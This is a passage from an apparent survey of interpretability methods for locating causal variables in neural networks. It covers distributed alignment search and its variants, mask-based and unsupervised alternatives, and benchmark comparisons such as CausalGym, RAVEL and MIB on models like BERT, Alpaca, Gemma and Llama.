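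The low scores in the third layer have a simple mathematical cause. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons in that layer. After a swap, its preference for "true" over "false" is therefore $f(s) + g(b)$, where $f(s)$ comes from the part copied from the source and $g(b)$ from the rest of the base's vector. Let the first pair match in source $s_1$ but not in $s_2$, and let the second pair match in base $b_1$ but not in $b_2$. If the copied part holds the result for the first pair, the network must satisfy

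$$f(s_1) + g(b_1) > 0, \quad f(s_2) + g(b_1) < 0,$$
$$f(s_1) + g(b_2) < 0, \quad f(s_2) + g(b_2) > 0.$$

The first line requires $f(s_1)$ to be larger than $f(s_2)$, and the second requires it to be smaller. At least one of the four swaps must therefore fail, so no rotation can score above 75% in this layer if the four cases are equally common. The observed scores are lower, at about 50%, probably because the network has already merged the two comparisons into its answer.

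Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment from ten random starting points and tested on held-out pairs. Rotations again did well in the first layer and much worse in the third, but non-linear maps showed no such drop. The pattern in the original table therefore did not come from testing on the training pairs.

### Negation and entailment in BERT

The second experiment reused the task from the 2020 search, in which BERT predicts whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. The proposed algorithm has two true-or-false variables. One records whether the sentences contain "not", and the other records whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal".

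Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on the task until it made no errors. They looked only at the vector that BERT uses to compute its final classification, which belongs to a special token at the start of the input. Rotating the vectors at all positions together would have required about 15 billion parameters.

In layer 9 of 12, DAS found both variables. IIA was 100% with 256 directions for each variable, a size at which swapping both replaces 512 of the vector's 768 dimensions, but it was still 99% with 128 directions each and 96% with 64. The closest assignment of individual neurons scored 51%. IIA was only 65% to 67% in layer 7 and 86% to 92% in layer 11.

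The 2020 search had found only a small group of examples on which every swap worked. The two results are not directly comparable, because the newer experiment trained a rotation and used a model with perfect accuracy on the task. Still, both are consistent with the variable occupying only part of a vector, whereas the earlier search swapped whole vectors.

The hypotheses were harder to tell apart than in the equality network. An algorithm that stores only the identity of one of the two words, and computes the rest later, scored 93% to 96% in the same layer, whereas the corresponding alternative in the equality network stayed near chance.

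*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* describes a 2026 replication with the same settings and 256 directions per variable. Three runs gave IIAs of 87%, 89% and 95%. IIA can vary this much with the starting point, and reporting only the best of the three runs would hide that variation.

### Looking inside a learned subspace

A subspace can pass the test for a relation without encoding the relation itself. Suppose it encodes the words "dog" and "mammal". If we copy both words into another run, the later layers compute from them that one entails the other. The output then changes just as it would if the subspace had encoded "entails" directly.

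To check for this, Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation and trained a second one to find a smaller subspace inside the first. This subspace was half the size and had to hold the identity of one of the inputs to the relation. The search succeeded in BERT, with an IIA of 97% to 98% for the identity of a word, but failed in the equality network, where the IIA for the identity of the first object was 50% to 51%. They concluded that BERT's "entailment" subspace actually stores the identities of two words, whereas the equality network represents the relation separately from the objects.

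The way they built the word test leaves some doubt about whether the subspace found in BERT holds word identity or only the relation between the two words. To keep the correct answer clear, they chose each new word to be more general or more specific than the word in the base's first sentence, then wrote new source sentences around the new pair. If the source contains the same first word as the base, its two words already stand in the relation that the swap should produce, so a subspace that held only the relation would pass the test too. A source that paired the new word with a different first word, so that its relation differed from the one expected after the swap, would distinguish the two possibilities.

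The result for the equality network also has more than one reading. In his tutorial, Geiger sets the weights of a small network by hand so that its first layer computes $\max(a-b, 0)$ and $\max(b-a, 0)$ for the first pair of objects $a$ and $b$, and the same for the second pair. Swapping the neurons for one pair or both gives the predicted answer on all 2,048 test examples, even though these neurons hold the difference between two objects and not just whether they are equal. Neither object can be recovered from the difference alone, so a second rotation would fail to find the first object here too. The failed search in the trained network is good evidence that the subspace no longer holds the separate objects, but it doesn't show whether the subspace holds a truth value or a measure of how different the objects are.

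### Networks that have learned nothing

A rotation of a wide layer has many parameters, and DAS might use them to produce the predicted answers from a network that doesn't implement the hypothesized algorithm. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running DAS on equality networks with random, untrained weights. According to *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, IIA stayed near chance in small networks but rose with layer width, reaching 64% when a layer was 256 times as wide as the input.

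A likely reason is that each neuron in a random layer computes a different arbitrary function of the input. With enough neurons, some combination of them will roughly track whether two objects match and also happen to influence the output. DAS can find that combination even though the untrained network never learned to compare anything. The appropriate baseline for a wide network is therefore the DAS score on an untrained network of the same width, which may be well above 50%.

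The replication added this control for BERT, which the original experiments lacked. DAS did not find the algorithm in a BERT with random weights, where the reported IIA was between 36% and 39% for subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. *Sanity Checks* describes this as well below chance, which would be strange for a choice between two labels. The same page reports task performance as F1, which is only 0.33 when a model always gives the same one of two equally common labels. If the IIA figures were calculated in a similar way, they mean only that the swap does not change the random model's output.

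The replication also tested false hypotheses on the trained BERT. IIA was 51% when the correct answers were randomly shuffled among the training pairs, and 50% with two made-up variables unrelated to the sentences. The rotation was not flexible enough to fit arbitrary answers, although a false hypothesis that resembles the true one would have been a harder test.

The results for partly randomized networks were less reassuring. When only BERT's final classifier had random weights, its F1 score on the task fell from nearly 1 to 0.76, but IIA remained at 95%. Randomizing layer 11 as well reduced the F1 score to 0.33, the level of a model that always gives the same answer, and IIA was still 68%. The layers up to the swap site kept their trained weights, so the information about negation and entailment presumably remained there. DAS may have found directions through which this information could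 affect the output, even though the randomized layers had not been trained to use it.

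## How else can the part to be swapped be chosen?

Full-vector patching and distributed alignment search (DAS) are two versions of the same procedure. An invertible function, called a featurizer or alignment map, first re-expresses the activation vector in new coordinates. The swap takes some of these coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and the inverse function turns the result back into an activation vector. Mueller and colleagues build their benchmark on this scheme. With $F$ for the featurizer, it reads

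$$h' = F^{-1}\big(m \circ F(h_s) + (1-m) \circ F(h_b)\big),$$

where $m$ is a list with a 1 for every coordinate to swap and a 0 for every coordinate to keep, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In full-vector patching, $F$ leaves the vector unchanged and $m$ contains only ones. In DAS, $F$ is a learned rotation and $m$ has ones in the first $k$ places, with $k$ fixed in advance. Other methods learn $m$ instead of $F$, learn both, or get by with fewer labels.

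### Selecting from ready-made coordinates

The cheapest option is to keep $F$ fixed and learn only $m$. If $F$ leaves the vector unchanged, the coordinates are individual neurons and $m$ picks out a group of them. There are far too many groups to test one by one, so researchers use gradient descent on a mask whose entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

$$m_i = \sigma(a_i / T).$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into that range, the $a_i$ are trainable, and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during training. With $a_i = 0.5$, the entry is 0.62 at $T = 1$, so the swapped coordinate is 62% source and 38% base. At $T = 0.01$ the entry is almost exactly 1. Mueller and colleagues lower $T$ from 1 to 0.01 and use the same loss as DAS, the cross-entropy with the causal model's answer. In *RAVEL*, a benchmark of facts about cities, people and other entities, Huang, Wu and colleagues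 (2024) add a penalty that favors smaller groups.

A mask over 4,096 neurons has 4,096 numbers to learn, while DAS with 16 directions has 65,536. But a mask can only select among the axes it is applied to, so no mask over neurons can separate the two values in the two-neuron network for "p and q".

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds different axes without labels. It finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Whether these axes match a causal variable depends on the data. If $p$ and $q$ are independent and each is true half the time, the two-neuron network's activations vary equally in every direction, so any rotation gives equally valid principal components. If $q$ is instead true on 90% of inputs, the variances along the $p$ and $q$ directions are 0.25 and 0.09, and PCA finds exactly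 the right axes.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also learn without labels, but their dictionaries contain more features than the vector has entries. Huang and colleagues trained one with 16,384 features on Llama 2 vectors with 4,096 entries, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. Mueller and colleagues used public dictionaries for Gemma and Llama models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) groups SAEs with PCA and DAS as sources of linear features, whose values come from projecting the vector onto a line.

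An SAE does not fit the scheme exactly, because it rebuilds the vector with some error and so has no true inverse. Mueller and colleagues add the base's error back after the swap. If $f_b$ and $f_s$ are the feature values on base and source, and $D$ turns features back into a vector, the result is

$$h' = D\big(m \circ f_s + (1-m) \circ f_b\big) + \big(h_b - D(f_b)\big).$$

This correctly gives $h_b$ when the mask selects nothing. When the mask selects every feature, the result is $D(f_s)$ plus the base's error instead of $h_s$. Any part of a variable that the dictionary misses therefore keeps its base value, however good the mask is.

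Principal components and SAE features are unlabeled, so the researcher must still find out which ones belong to the variable. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features and kept the features with large weights. This rule selects features that contain the information, which may not be the ones the model uses. A poor score for SAE features under this rule could therefore be due to the classifier rather than the SAE dictionary. Mueller and colleagues instead trained the mask on swaps, which selects features for their effect on the output.

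### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS needs no separate selection step, but the researcher has to choose $k$. Mueller and colleagues set $k$ to 16 for the carry and for the position of the right option, and to half of the vector's dimensions for the answer letter, because token embeddings occupy more dimensions. Huang and colleagues found that larger subspaces generally transfer the intended attribute more often but also disturb other attributes more.

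Boundless DAS, the method that *Interpretability at Scale* introduced, learns $k$ along with the rotation. It lines up the rotated coordinates in order and gives each variable a stretch of them between two boundaries, $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$. The mask entry for coordinate $i$ is

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is again a temperature. Suppose a variable's boundaries are 0 and 100. At $\beta = 10$, the swap takes 73% of coordinate 90 and 27% of coordinate 110 from the source. At $\beta = 1$, it takes practically all of coordinate 90 and none of coordinate 110. A hard cut-off would give gradient descent nothing to work with, since moving it from 100.2 to 100.4 changes no coordinate. With soft edges, the same move changes the output slightly, so training can shift the boundary. For the final test, the researchers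 round the mask to zeros and ones.

For a vector with 1,024 entries, an exhaustive search with ordinary DAS would take 1,024 training runs per variable, one for each possible size, while Boundless DAS takes one run in total per variable. In practice, researchers using ordinary DAS try only a few sizes, so the benefit of Boundless DAS is that it avoids the risk of skipping the right one. However, each run is more computationally demanding because the boundary can move anywhere, so training needs the whole rotation matrix, which has 16.8 million entries for a vector of length 4,096.

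Researchers also still have to search over sites. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used Boundless DAS to study how models choose between "he", "she" and "they". In the smaller models, they trained it at every second layer. This took too much compute for models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, so they picked layers by swapping whole vectors on 200 examples.

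### Price tags in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) tested Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Alpaca is much weaker than current models, but the study's checks are still unusually thorough.

The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes only if an item costs between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and otherwise no. A price follows. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly. The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. They trained Boundless DAS in seven layers, at the tokens from the price to the end of the prompt, and took the best of three random starts. The highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for each algorithm was:

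| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 70% | 60% |
| The pair of bounds | 72% | 60% |

The first two algorithms are compatible, since the second contains the first one's variable. Their scores can exceed Alpaca's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error. The results of the comparisons appeared around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, and later at the final token. Swaps at the tokens in between had much less effect. This pattern suggests that the model finishes the comparison early and copies the result to where it is used. Each variable took up only 5–10% of the vector.

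A learned rotation could have fitted details of the prompts, so the researchers froze it and changed the task. A rotation trained on the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars gave an IIA of 94% on that bracket and 95% on the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51. For the two-comparison algorithm, IIA stayed at 83% when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". Changing the answer words lowered IIA mainly in the last layers at the final token, where the subspace had probably mixed the comparison with the word to output. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, IIA still reached 71% at the best site, and the map of scores resembled the original. Alpaca may make the same comparisons on these questions but narrowly miss the right answer.

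The researchers also trained Boundless DAS on a LLaMA with random weights. IIA in its first layer reached 69%, close to the 66% for always giving the most common answer. The learned subspace could push the output towards "yes" or "no" without telling the cases apart, and it could also be trained to push the output towards "dog" and "give". IIA fell to zero on every changed version of the task and in a second random model. Because random weights can reach 69%, the 70% and 72% in the table look like failures, but the transfer to new brackets is hard to explain unless Alpaca compares the price with the bounds.

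The low scores are evidence that Alpaca doesn't represent the midpoint or the pair of bounds in a linear subspace, but it could still represent either of them in a non-linear form that a rotation can't isolate.

### Leaving other attributes alone

A subspace can pass every test for one variable and still contain information about others. Huang and colleagues studied this with facts about cities. Suppose the source mentions Tokyo and the swap should transfer only the continent. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". If all the training questions are about continents, the DAS objective doesn't penalize a subspace that also includes the language.

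Multi-task DAS adds the second kind of question to the loss. Let $A$ be the attribute to transfer, with values $A_b$ and $A_s$ for the entities in base and source, and let $n$ be the number of other attributes. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(A_s \mid \text{base asks for } A\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathrm{CE}\big(A^*_b \mid \text{base asks for } A^*\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between the model's output after the swap and the value given. The first part rewards a change to the source's value, and the second rewards leaving the other answers as they were. A mask can use the same loss.

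Multi-task DAS uses the same featurizer as ordinary DAS. In a causal model with one variable per attribute, swapping the continent already leaves the language unchanged, so multi-task DAS amounts to ordinary DAS on a wider set of pairs. The wider set still had a large effect. With ordinary DAS in Llama 2 7B, swapping the continent subspace also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time, while multi-task DAS kept most such side effects small. Two pairs of attributes, country with language and latitude with longitude, stayed entangled. All five supervised methods in the comparison had trouble with these pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in the model's representations rather than in any one training objective.

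### A second network that chooses the site

The methods so far need someone to choose the token position. Huang and colleagues always used the last token of the entity's name, although the information may be elsewhere. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second network to choose the position. This network is an eight-block transformer that reads a description such as "the country of a city". It can also attend to the target model's activations on the base and source prompts, for example "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris".

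From these, the network computes a score for every pair of base and source tokens, and a score for leaving each base token alone. During training, a base token can receive a weighted mixture of several source vectors, which keeps the choice differentiable. A penalty that starts halfway through training discourages matching one source token with several base tokens. At test time, only the strongest one-to-one matches remain. In the example, the network pairs "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", with "Paris", and the swap makes the model answer "France".

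The second network also adjusts the subspace. Generating 128 directions of length 4,096 from scratch would be expensive, and they would have to stay at right angles. Instead, the network produces a single vector $v$ and uses it to reflect a learned set of directions that all pairs share:

$$H = I - 2\,\frac{v v^\top}{v^\top v}.$$

This matrix, called a Householder transformation, is a mirror reflection. It changes where the directions point but not the angles between them.

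One trained network can thus handle many attributes without a separate search over positions, although the layer is still fixed. This flexibility also makes its successes harder to interpret. Because $v$ depends on both prompts, the subspace for "country" can differ from one pair to the next, whereas DAS must find one subspace that works for all pairs. The second network could also learn a shortcut. It is given the attribute to transfer and can infer from the base prompt which attribute the question is about, so it could turn off the swap whenever the two differ, without isolating anything. Sun and colleagues apply a mask to the base prompt to guard against such solutions, and they warn that a powerful enough method may add information to the model instead of finding what is there.

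### Taking the answers from the model itself

All these methods train on answers from a causal model. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA uses only the causal model's answer after a swap, not its inner steps. They therefore ask the researcher only for a list of the answers that the variable's values can lead to and a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

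Take a question about the color of coconuts, with four options labelled X, C, P and A. The list is simply those labels in order, one for each possible position of the right option. If the model gives "C" a probability of 0.70 and the other labels 0.05 each, the four add up to 0.85. Dividing by that total gives the model's "reading" of the position:

$$q = (0.06,\ 0.82,\ 0.06,\ 0.06).$$

The source can have entirely different labels, say K, B, Q and D, because its reading also refers to positions. For this variable, the swap should give the base the source's reading. If the source's reading favors the fourth position, the base should now lead to "A". Training adjusts a $k$-dimensional subspace, as in DAS, until the reading after the swap is close to the source's. The pairs are random, and the targets come from the unmodified model, so they include its uncertainty and errors.

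With equal training, this method scored 90% on the position variable in Gemma-2 2B and DAS scored 92%, and scores varied by about a point between runs. Muratore and Mathis also tested how much carefully matched pairs contribute, and having many different sources mattered far more than matching them by hand. Shuffling which source went with which base lowered the score by less than 0.1 percentage points when the targets came from the model. Drawing all sources from the 108 prompts that also served as bases lowered it from 90% to 84%.

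Training the subspace on the model's own outputs rather than the correct answers has a clear advantage when the model is wrong. On school science questions, Muratore and Mathis swapped the position subspace from 111 sources that the model had answered incorrectly. The model then gave its answer to the source on the base input in 86% of cases, compared with 72% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. The swap transfers what the model computed, which for these sources differs from the correct answer. Using only the model's choice as the label gave 79%, and most of the remaining gain came from also keeping its degree of confidence.

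The method saves less labeling for some variables. For the carry in 47+28, the list contains 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry, so writing the list requires solving the problem. The main experiments also discard questions that the model gets wrong, which requires knowing the correct answers, although dropping this filter lowered the score by only 0.9 points in Gemma. On facts about cities, the method did worse than DAS throughout. The model's predictions are a poor training signal for these facts, because it often spreads its probability over many entries in the list, and its top entry for the continent was right on only 44% of prompts.

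Muratore and Mathis also used the list of answers to train a small linear map that moves the activations within the subspace towards any reading they choose, with no source input. The map produced the requested position in 95% of cases, but the requested carry in only 64%, where chance is 50%.

### Splitting the space without a hypothesis

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) divide the whole activation space into subspaces without using a causal model, then examine what each subspace contains.

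Their method relies on the fact that a variable has only one value at a time: if the previous word is "the", it isn't any other word. Imagine a three-dimensional space in which one variable has three possible directions in the horizontal plane and another has two along the vertical axis. Seen from above, every activation lies on one of three lines, so each point has close neighbors. From the side, the two variables mix, and the points spread over the whole plane. The right division is therefore the one in which points have close neighbors within each subspace. Training looks for the rotation $R$ that minimizes

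$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{dist}\big(\hat{h}_n^{(s)},\ \hat{h}_{n^*}^{(s)}\big),$$

where $\hat{h}_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated vector $R h_n$ that falls in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbor there. To find the sizes, Huang and Hahn start with many small subspaces and regularly estimate how much information each pair shares. They merge pairs that share too much and stop when none are left.

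Huang and Hahn checked the result in GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had established what information certain layers pass on, such as the position of the repeated name in the IOI task. They swapped one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how far the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces. The coefficient is 0 when the effect is spread evenly and near 1 when a single subspace has all of it. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of SAE features, 0.38 for the better of two PCA versions and 0.21 for a random rotation. The 0.71 somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they chose the training settings that did best on these same tests.

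In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B received prompts that state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask for the field. The model followed the prompt about 60% of the time and otherwise answered from memory. Swapping in one 256-dimensional subspace from a prompt with an invented name, which the model had no memory of, made it follow the prompt every time. Swapping the same subspace changed nothing when the source prompt had the invented name only in its first sentence, which breaks the link to the prompt's claim. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the use of the prompt.

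The method searches for subspaces without supervision, but testing them in these experiments still required hand-made pairs of inputs. The initial subspaces also had at least 32 dimensions. A variable with only a few values, such as a carry, might need far fewer, so its subspace might also contain something else.

### What each method requires

In the table below, "answers" means the causal model's answer for each pair of inputs.

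| Method | What is learned | Supervision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vector patching | Nothing | Answers, for scoring only | One swap per pair and site |
| Mask over neurons | Which neurons to swap | Answers | One short training run per site |
| Mask over principal components | Which components to swap | Answers for the mask, none for the components | Collecting activations, then one run per site |
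| Mask over SAE features | Which features to swap | Answers for the mask, none for the dictionary | A large dictionary for each layer, unless a public one exists |
| DAS | $k$ directions | Answers | One run per site and value of $k$ |
| Boundless DAS | A full rotation and $k$ | Answers | A full-size matrix per site |
| Multi-task DAS | $k$ directions | Answers, including for questions about other attributes | More prompts, and one run per site and value of $k$ |
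| HyperDAS | A network that picks token positions and adjusts the subspace | Answers and a description of each attribute | Training a second transformer for a chosen layer |
| Programmable Semantic Interventions | $k$ directions | A list of possible answers and a rule; usually also correct answers for filtering | One run per site and value of $k$ |
| Unsupervised splitting | A full rotation and the size of every subspace | None for the split; chosen input pairs to identify the contents | Repeated nearest-neighbor searches over many activations |

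## Which method locates variables best?

In most published comparisons, distributed alignment search (DAS) locates variables more reliably than masks over neurons, principal components or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Its lead over full-vector patching is large when researchers average over a model's layers. At the best layer, the lead is still large for some variables but disappears for others. The ranking also depends on whether researchers score a method only on changing the output or also on leaving other information unchanged.

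### Two benchmarks from 2024

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared methods on English grammar. They turned an existing collection of test sentences into templates for 29 tasks. One template produces pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". The first should continue with "is" and the second with "are", and the two differ in nothing else. For each pair, Arora and colleagues swapped the activation along a single direction and measured how far the model's preference moved from the base's verb $y_b$ to the source's verb $y_s$:

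$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability on the base input before the swap and $p'$ is the probability after it. If the swap changes the probability of "is" from 0.8 to 0.2 and that of "are" from 0.1 to 0.6, the score is $\log(8 \times 3)$, or about 3.2. A swap with no effect scores 0. Unlike interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), this log odds-ratio has no upper limit, so it keeps rising as a swap shifts more probability from "is" to "are", even after the model's answer has changed.

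CausalGym tested seven ways of choosing the direction in nine Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. DAS learned its direction from the effects of swaps on 400 training pairs. The other methods never used the model's output. One used the weights of a linear probe, and another used the difference between the average activations for the two labels, such as singular and plural. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the average score was 10.74 for DAS, 3.66 for the probe and 3.17 for the difference in means. These scores are logarithms of the change in odds, so the DAS score corresponds to a factor of about 46,000, compared with about 39 for the probe.

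A method that trains on the model's output can also find directions that change the output without representing number or any other grammatical feature. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on control tasks with arbitrary labels. They subtracted each method's control score from its real score and called the result selectivity. DAS had a selectivity of 3.34 in the same model, and the probe had 4.24. Subtracting raised the probe's score because some of its control scores were negative. The probe was more selective than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters. Tanyel and Ayvaz later calculated from the published tables that DAS was typically no more selective than full-vector patching at seven of the nine model sizes.

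The sentence pairs in CausalGym differ in one feature only, so they can't reveal whether a swap also transfers other information. Huang and colleagues designed their RAVEL benchmark to measure this with facts about entities, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each. The cause score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the chosen attribute, such as the continent. The isolation score is the share of questions about the other attributes to which the model still gives the base's answer. The final score is their average:

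$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

A swap that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect has a cause score near 100% and an isolation score near zero, while a swap that does nothing has the reverse. The two scores average about 50% in both cases, so only an average above 50% is evidence that the method has separated the attribute from the rest. Huang and colleagues also test each method on either entities or prompt wordings absent from its training data.

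Multi-task DAS had the best results in Llama 2 7B. It was trained to optimize exactly what the final score measures, which gave it an advantage over ordinary DAS. But the masks over neurons also had a multi-task version, so the training objective alone doesn't explain why multi-task DAS did best.

### A common set of tests

The two benchmarks used different models, tasks and scores, and nobody could combine their rankings. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to put methods through the same tests with fixed pairs of inputs. One part of MIB compares methods for finding circuits, the sets of components that a model needs for a task. The other part compares methods for locating variables, on five tasks:

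- multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, where the prompt states the answer
- multiple-choice science questions at school level, from the easier half of a dataset called ARC
- two-digit addition
- facts about cities, adapted from RAVEL
- indirect object identification (IOI)

The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, though not every task uses all four. Anyone can enter a new method by uploading a featurizer, its inverse and the list of coordinates to swap. The organizers then run the swaps on a private test set.

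For most tasks, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions at every layer, such as the last token of the prompt and the letter of the correct option, and kept the best position at each layer. The table gives the average IIA over layers in percent, with the best layer's score in brackets. The figures come from the published conference paper, which differs from earlier drafts in several places.

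| Method | Gemma-2: answer letter | Gemma-2: position of right option | Gemma-2: carry | Llama-3.1: answer letter | Llama-3.1: position of right option | Llama-3.1: carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 56 (69) | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 42 (56) | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 39 (56) | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) |
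| Mask over SAE features | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 42 (56) | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Full-vector patching | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 27 (34) | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |

The letter and position columns refer to the questions about colors. DAS has the highest average in every column. At the best layer, it still leads for the position and the carry, but not for the answer letter.

### One good layer or all of them

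Full-vector patching reaches 100% for the answer letter in Gemma, and DAS reaches 97%. The 100% was guaranteed because full-vector patching swaps the whole vector at the last layer of the final token. DAS could swap only half of that vector's dimensions, so it didn't have the same guarantee.

Averaged over layers, full-vector patching scores 61% and DAS 95%. Mueller and colleagues attribute the lower average to layers where the letter and the position share the same vector. The test uses three kinds of source input, which move the right option, change the letters, or do both. If swapping the whole vector transfers the position, and the model then looks up the letter at that position in the base input's list, the result matches the prediction for the letter only when the source and base have the same letters. This is true of one kind of source in three, so such a layer scores only about 33%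 for the letter, which lowers the average. If the vector also contains the letter, DAS can swap just the directions that hold it.

By the same arithmetic, the position variable has a floor of about 33% if the three kinds of source count equally. A swap with no effect passes whenever only the letters have changed, and a swap that transfers the letter instead of the position passes whenever only the position has changed. The whole vector's average of 44% in Gemma is therefore not far above the score of a useless site, though its best layer, at 77%, is well above it. Full-vector patching probably isolates the position only in a few layers, after the model has moved it to the final token and before it has looked up the letter. This fits the layer-by-layer results, in which information about the position moves from the correct letter's token to the final token in the middle layers, and the letter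 follows in later layers.

Testing whether Gemma represents the position at all requires only one good layer, so the relevant scores are 93% for DAS and 77% for full-vector patching. Following the position through the network requires results at every layer, and the gap between the methods' averages across layers is wider. But nobody knows what average a perfect method would get, because nobody knows at how many layers the tested tokens hold the position. A high average may partly reflect a method's ability to produce the predicted answer at layers where the model doesn't use the variable.

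Small differences between the best layers' scores mean little. Muratore and Mathis note that MIB's scores come from single training runs. At the site where they repeated an experiment, each pair of inputs counted for 0.8 points, which implies a test of about 125 pairs. A score of 90% on 125 pairs has a standard error of almost 3 points, and the best layer's score is the highest of more than 20 such scores. The scores of 97%, 99% and 100% for the answer letter in Gemma are therefore effectively tied.

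The science questions show a similar pattern with far more data. DAS averaged 88% for the letter in both Gemma and Llama. The whole vector averaged 63% in Gemma and 68% in Llama, but again reached 100% at its best layer. The contrast was more extreme in Qwen, the smallest model tested on multiple choice, where the whole vector averaged 35% for the letter on the color questions, compared with 86% for DAS, but reached 99% at its best layer. It also reached 99% for the position, so a researcher could have found both variables in Qwen without training anything.

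### Neurons, components and dictionary features

A mask over individual neurons usually came second to DAS. The gap is evidence that variables lie along directions that don't coincide with neurons, though DAS also has many more trainable parameters. SAE features did worse than neurons in all the multiple-choice averages, even though SAEs are meant to provide better units than neurons. For the position variable in Llama, SAE features averaged 58% and neurons 66%. Mueller and colleagues trained both masks on the effects of swaps, so the cause must be the features themselves or the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, rather than a poor rule for selecting features.

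Principal components did especially badly on the color questions. Mueller and colleagues suspect a shortage of data, since the training set has only about 100 questions. Principal component analysis can't find more components than it has activation vectors, and Gemma's vectors have 2,304 entries. A few hundred examples therefore leave most of the space uncovered, and a mask over the components can't swap what lies outside them. Results on the science task, which has over 2,000 training questions, support this explanation. Principal components averaged 78% for the letter in Gemma, up from 57% on the color questions, while neurons barely changed, at 82%. For the position in Llama, components beat neurons, 72% to 69%.

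For the IOI task, Mueller and colleagues tested attention heads in GPT-2 Small instead of the residual stream. Four heads lower the model's score for the repeated name, such as "John" in the sentence about Mary and John. Their outputs carry two signals, the name itself and its position. The causal model predicts the difference between the two names' scores, so the researchers measured mean squared error, where lower is better. They first looked for the best way to divide the four heads between the two variables. Swapping whole heads gave errors of 2.45 for the position and 2.82 for the name. Subspaces found by DAS reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08, and masks over neurons reduced them to 2.22 and 2.35. Dividing up the heads already separates much of the information, so a subspace has less to add.

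Later work has narrowed the gap between neurons and features learned without labels. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes MFA, which breaks activations down by the local shape of the regions they fall into, instead of using one set of directions for the whole space. With a mask to select its components, MFA beat SAE features by up to 15 points on the color questions and nearly matched the neuron mask in Gemma. On the city facts, it beat the neuron mask in five of six comparisons. These scores come from the validation set, not the private test set. They suggest that SAEs do poorly because of a weakness in their dictionaries, not because unsupervised features in general are weak.

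### The missing carry

None of the methods convincingly located the carry. A swap at a useless site scores about 25% if it has no effect. It can score about 50% if it transfers the source's entire answer, because it then succeeds on the half of the test made up of pairs like 17+75 and 11+71. Full-vector patching reached 45% at its best layer in Llama, close to this second baseline. DAS beat both baselines, with 65% in Llama and 69% in Gemma, but Mueller and colleagues describe the results as "only faint signs of success".

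Earlier drafts reported lower scores for DAS in Gemma, 31% on average and 35% at best, which put it below the neuron mask. Some later papers still repeat those figures, and a reader who relies on them would conclude that DAS does hardly better than chance in Gemma.

Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have no carry variable because they add by some other method, or they may represent the carry in a non-linear form that no rotation can isolate. They cite as an example the "onion" representations that other researchers found in small recurrent networks. These networks store the items of a sequence at different magnitudes instead of in different directions, so no linear subspace separates the items.

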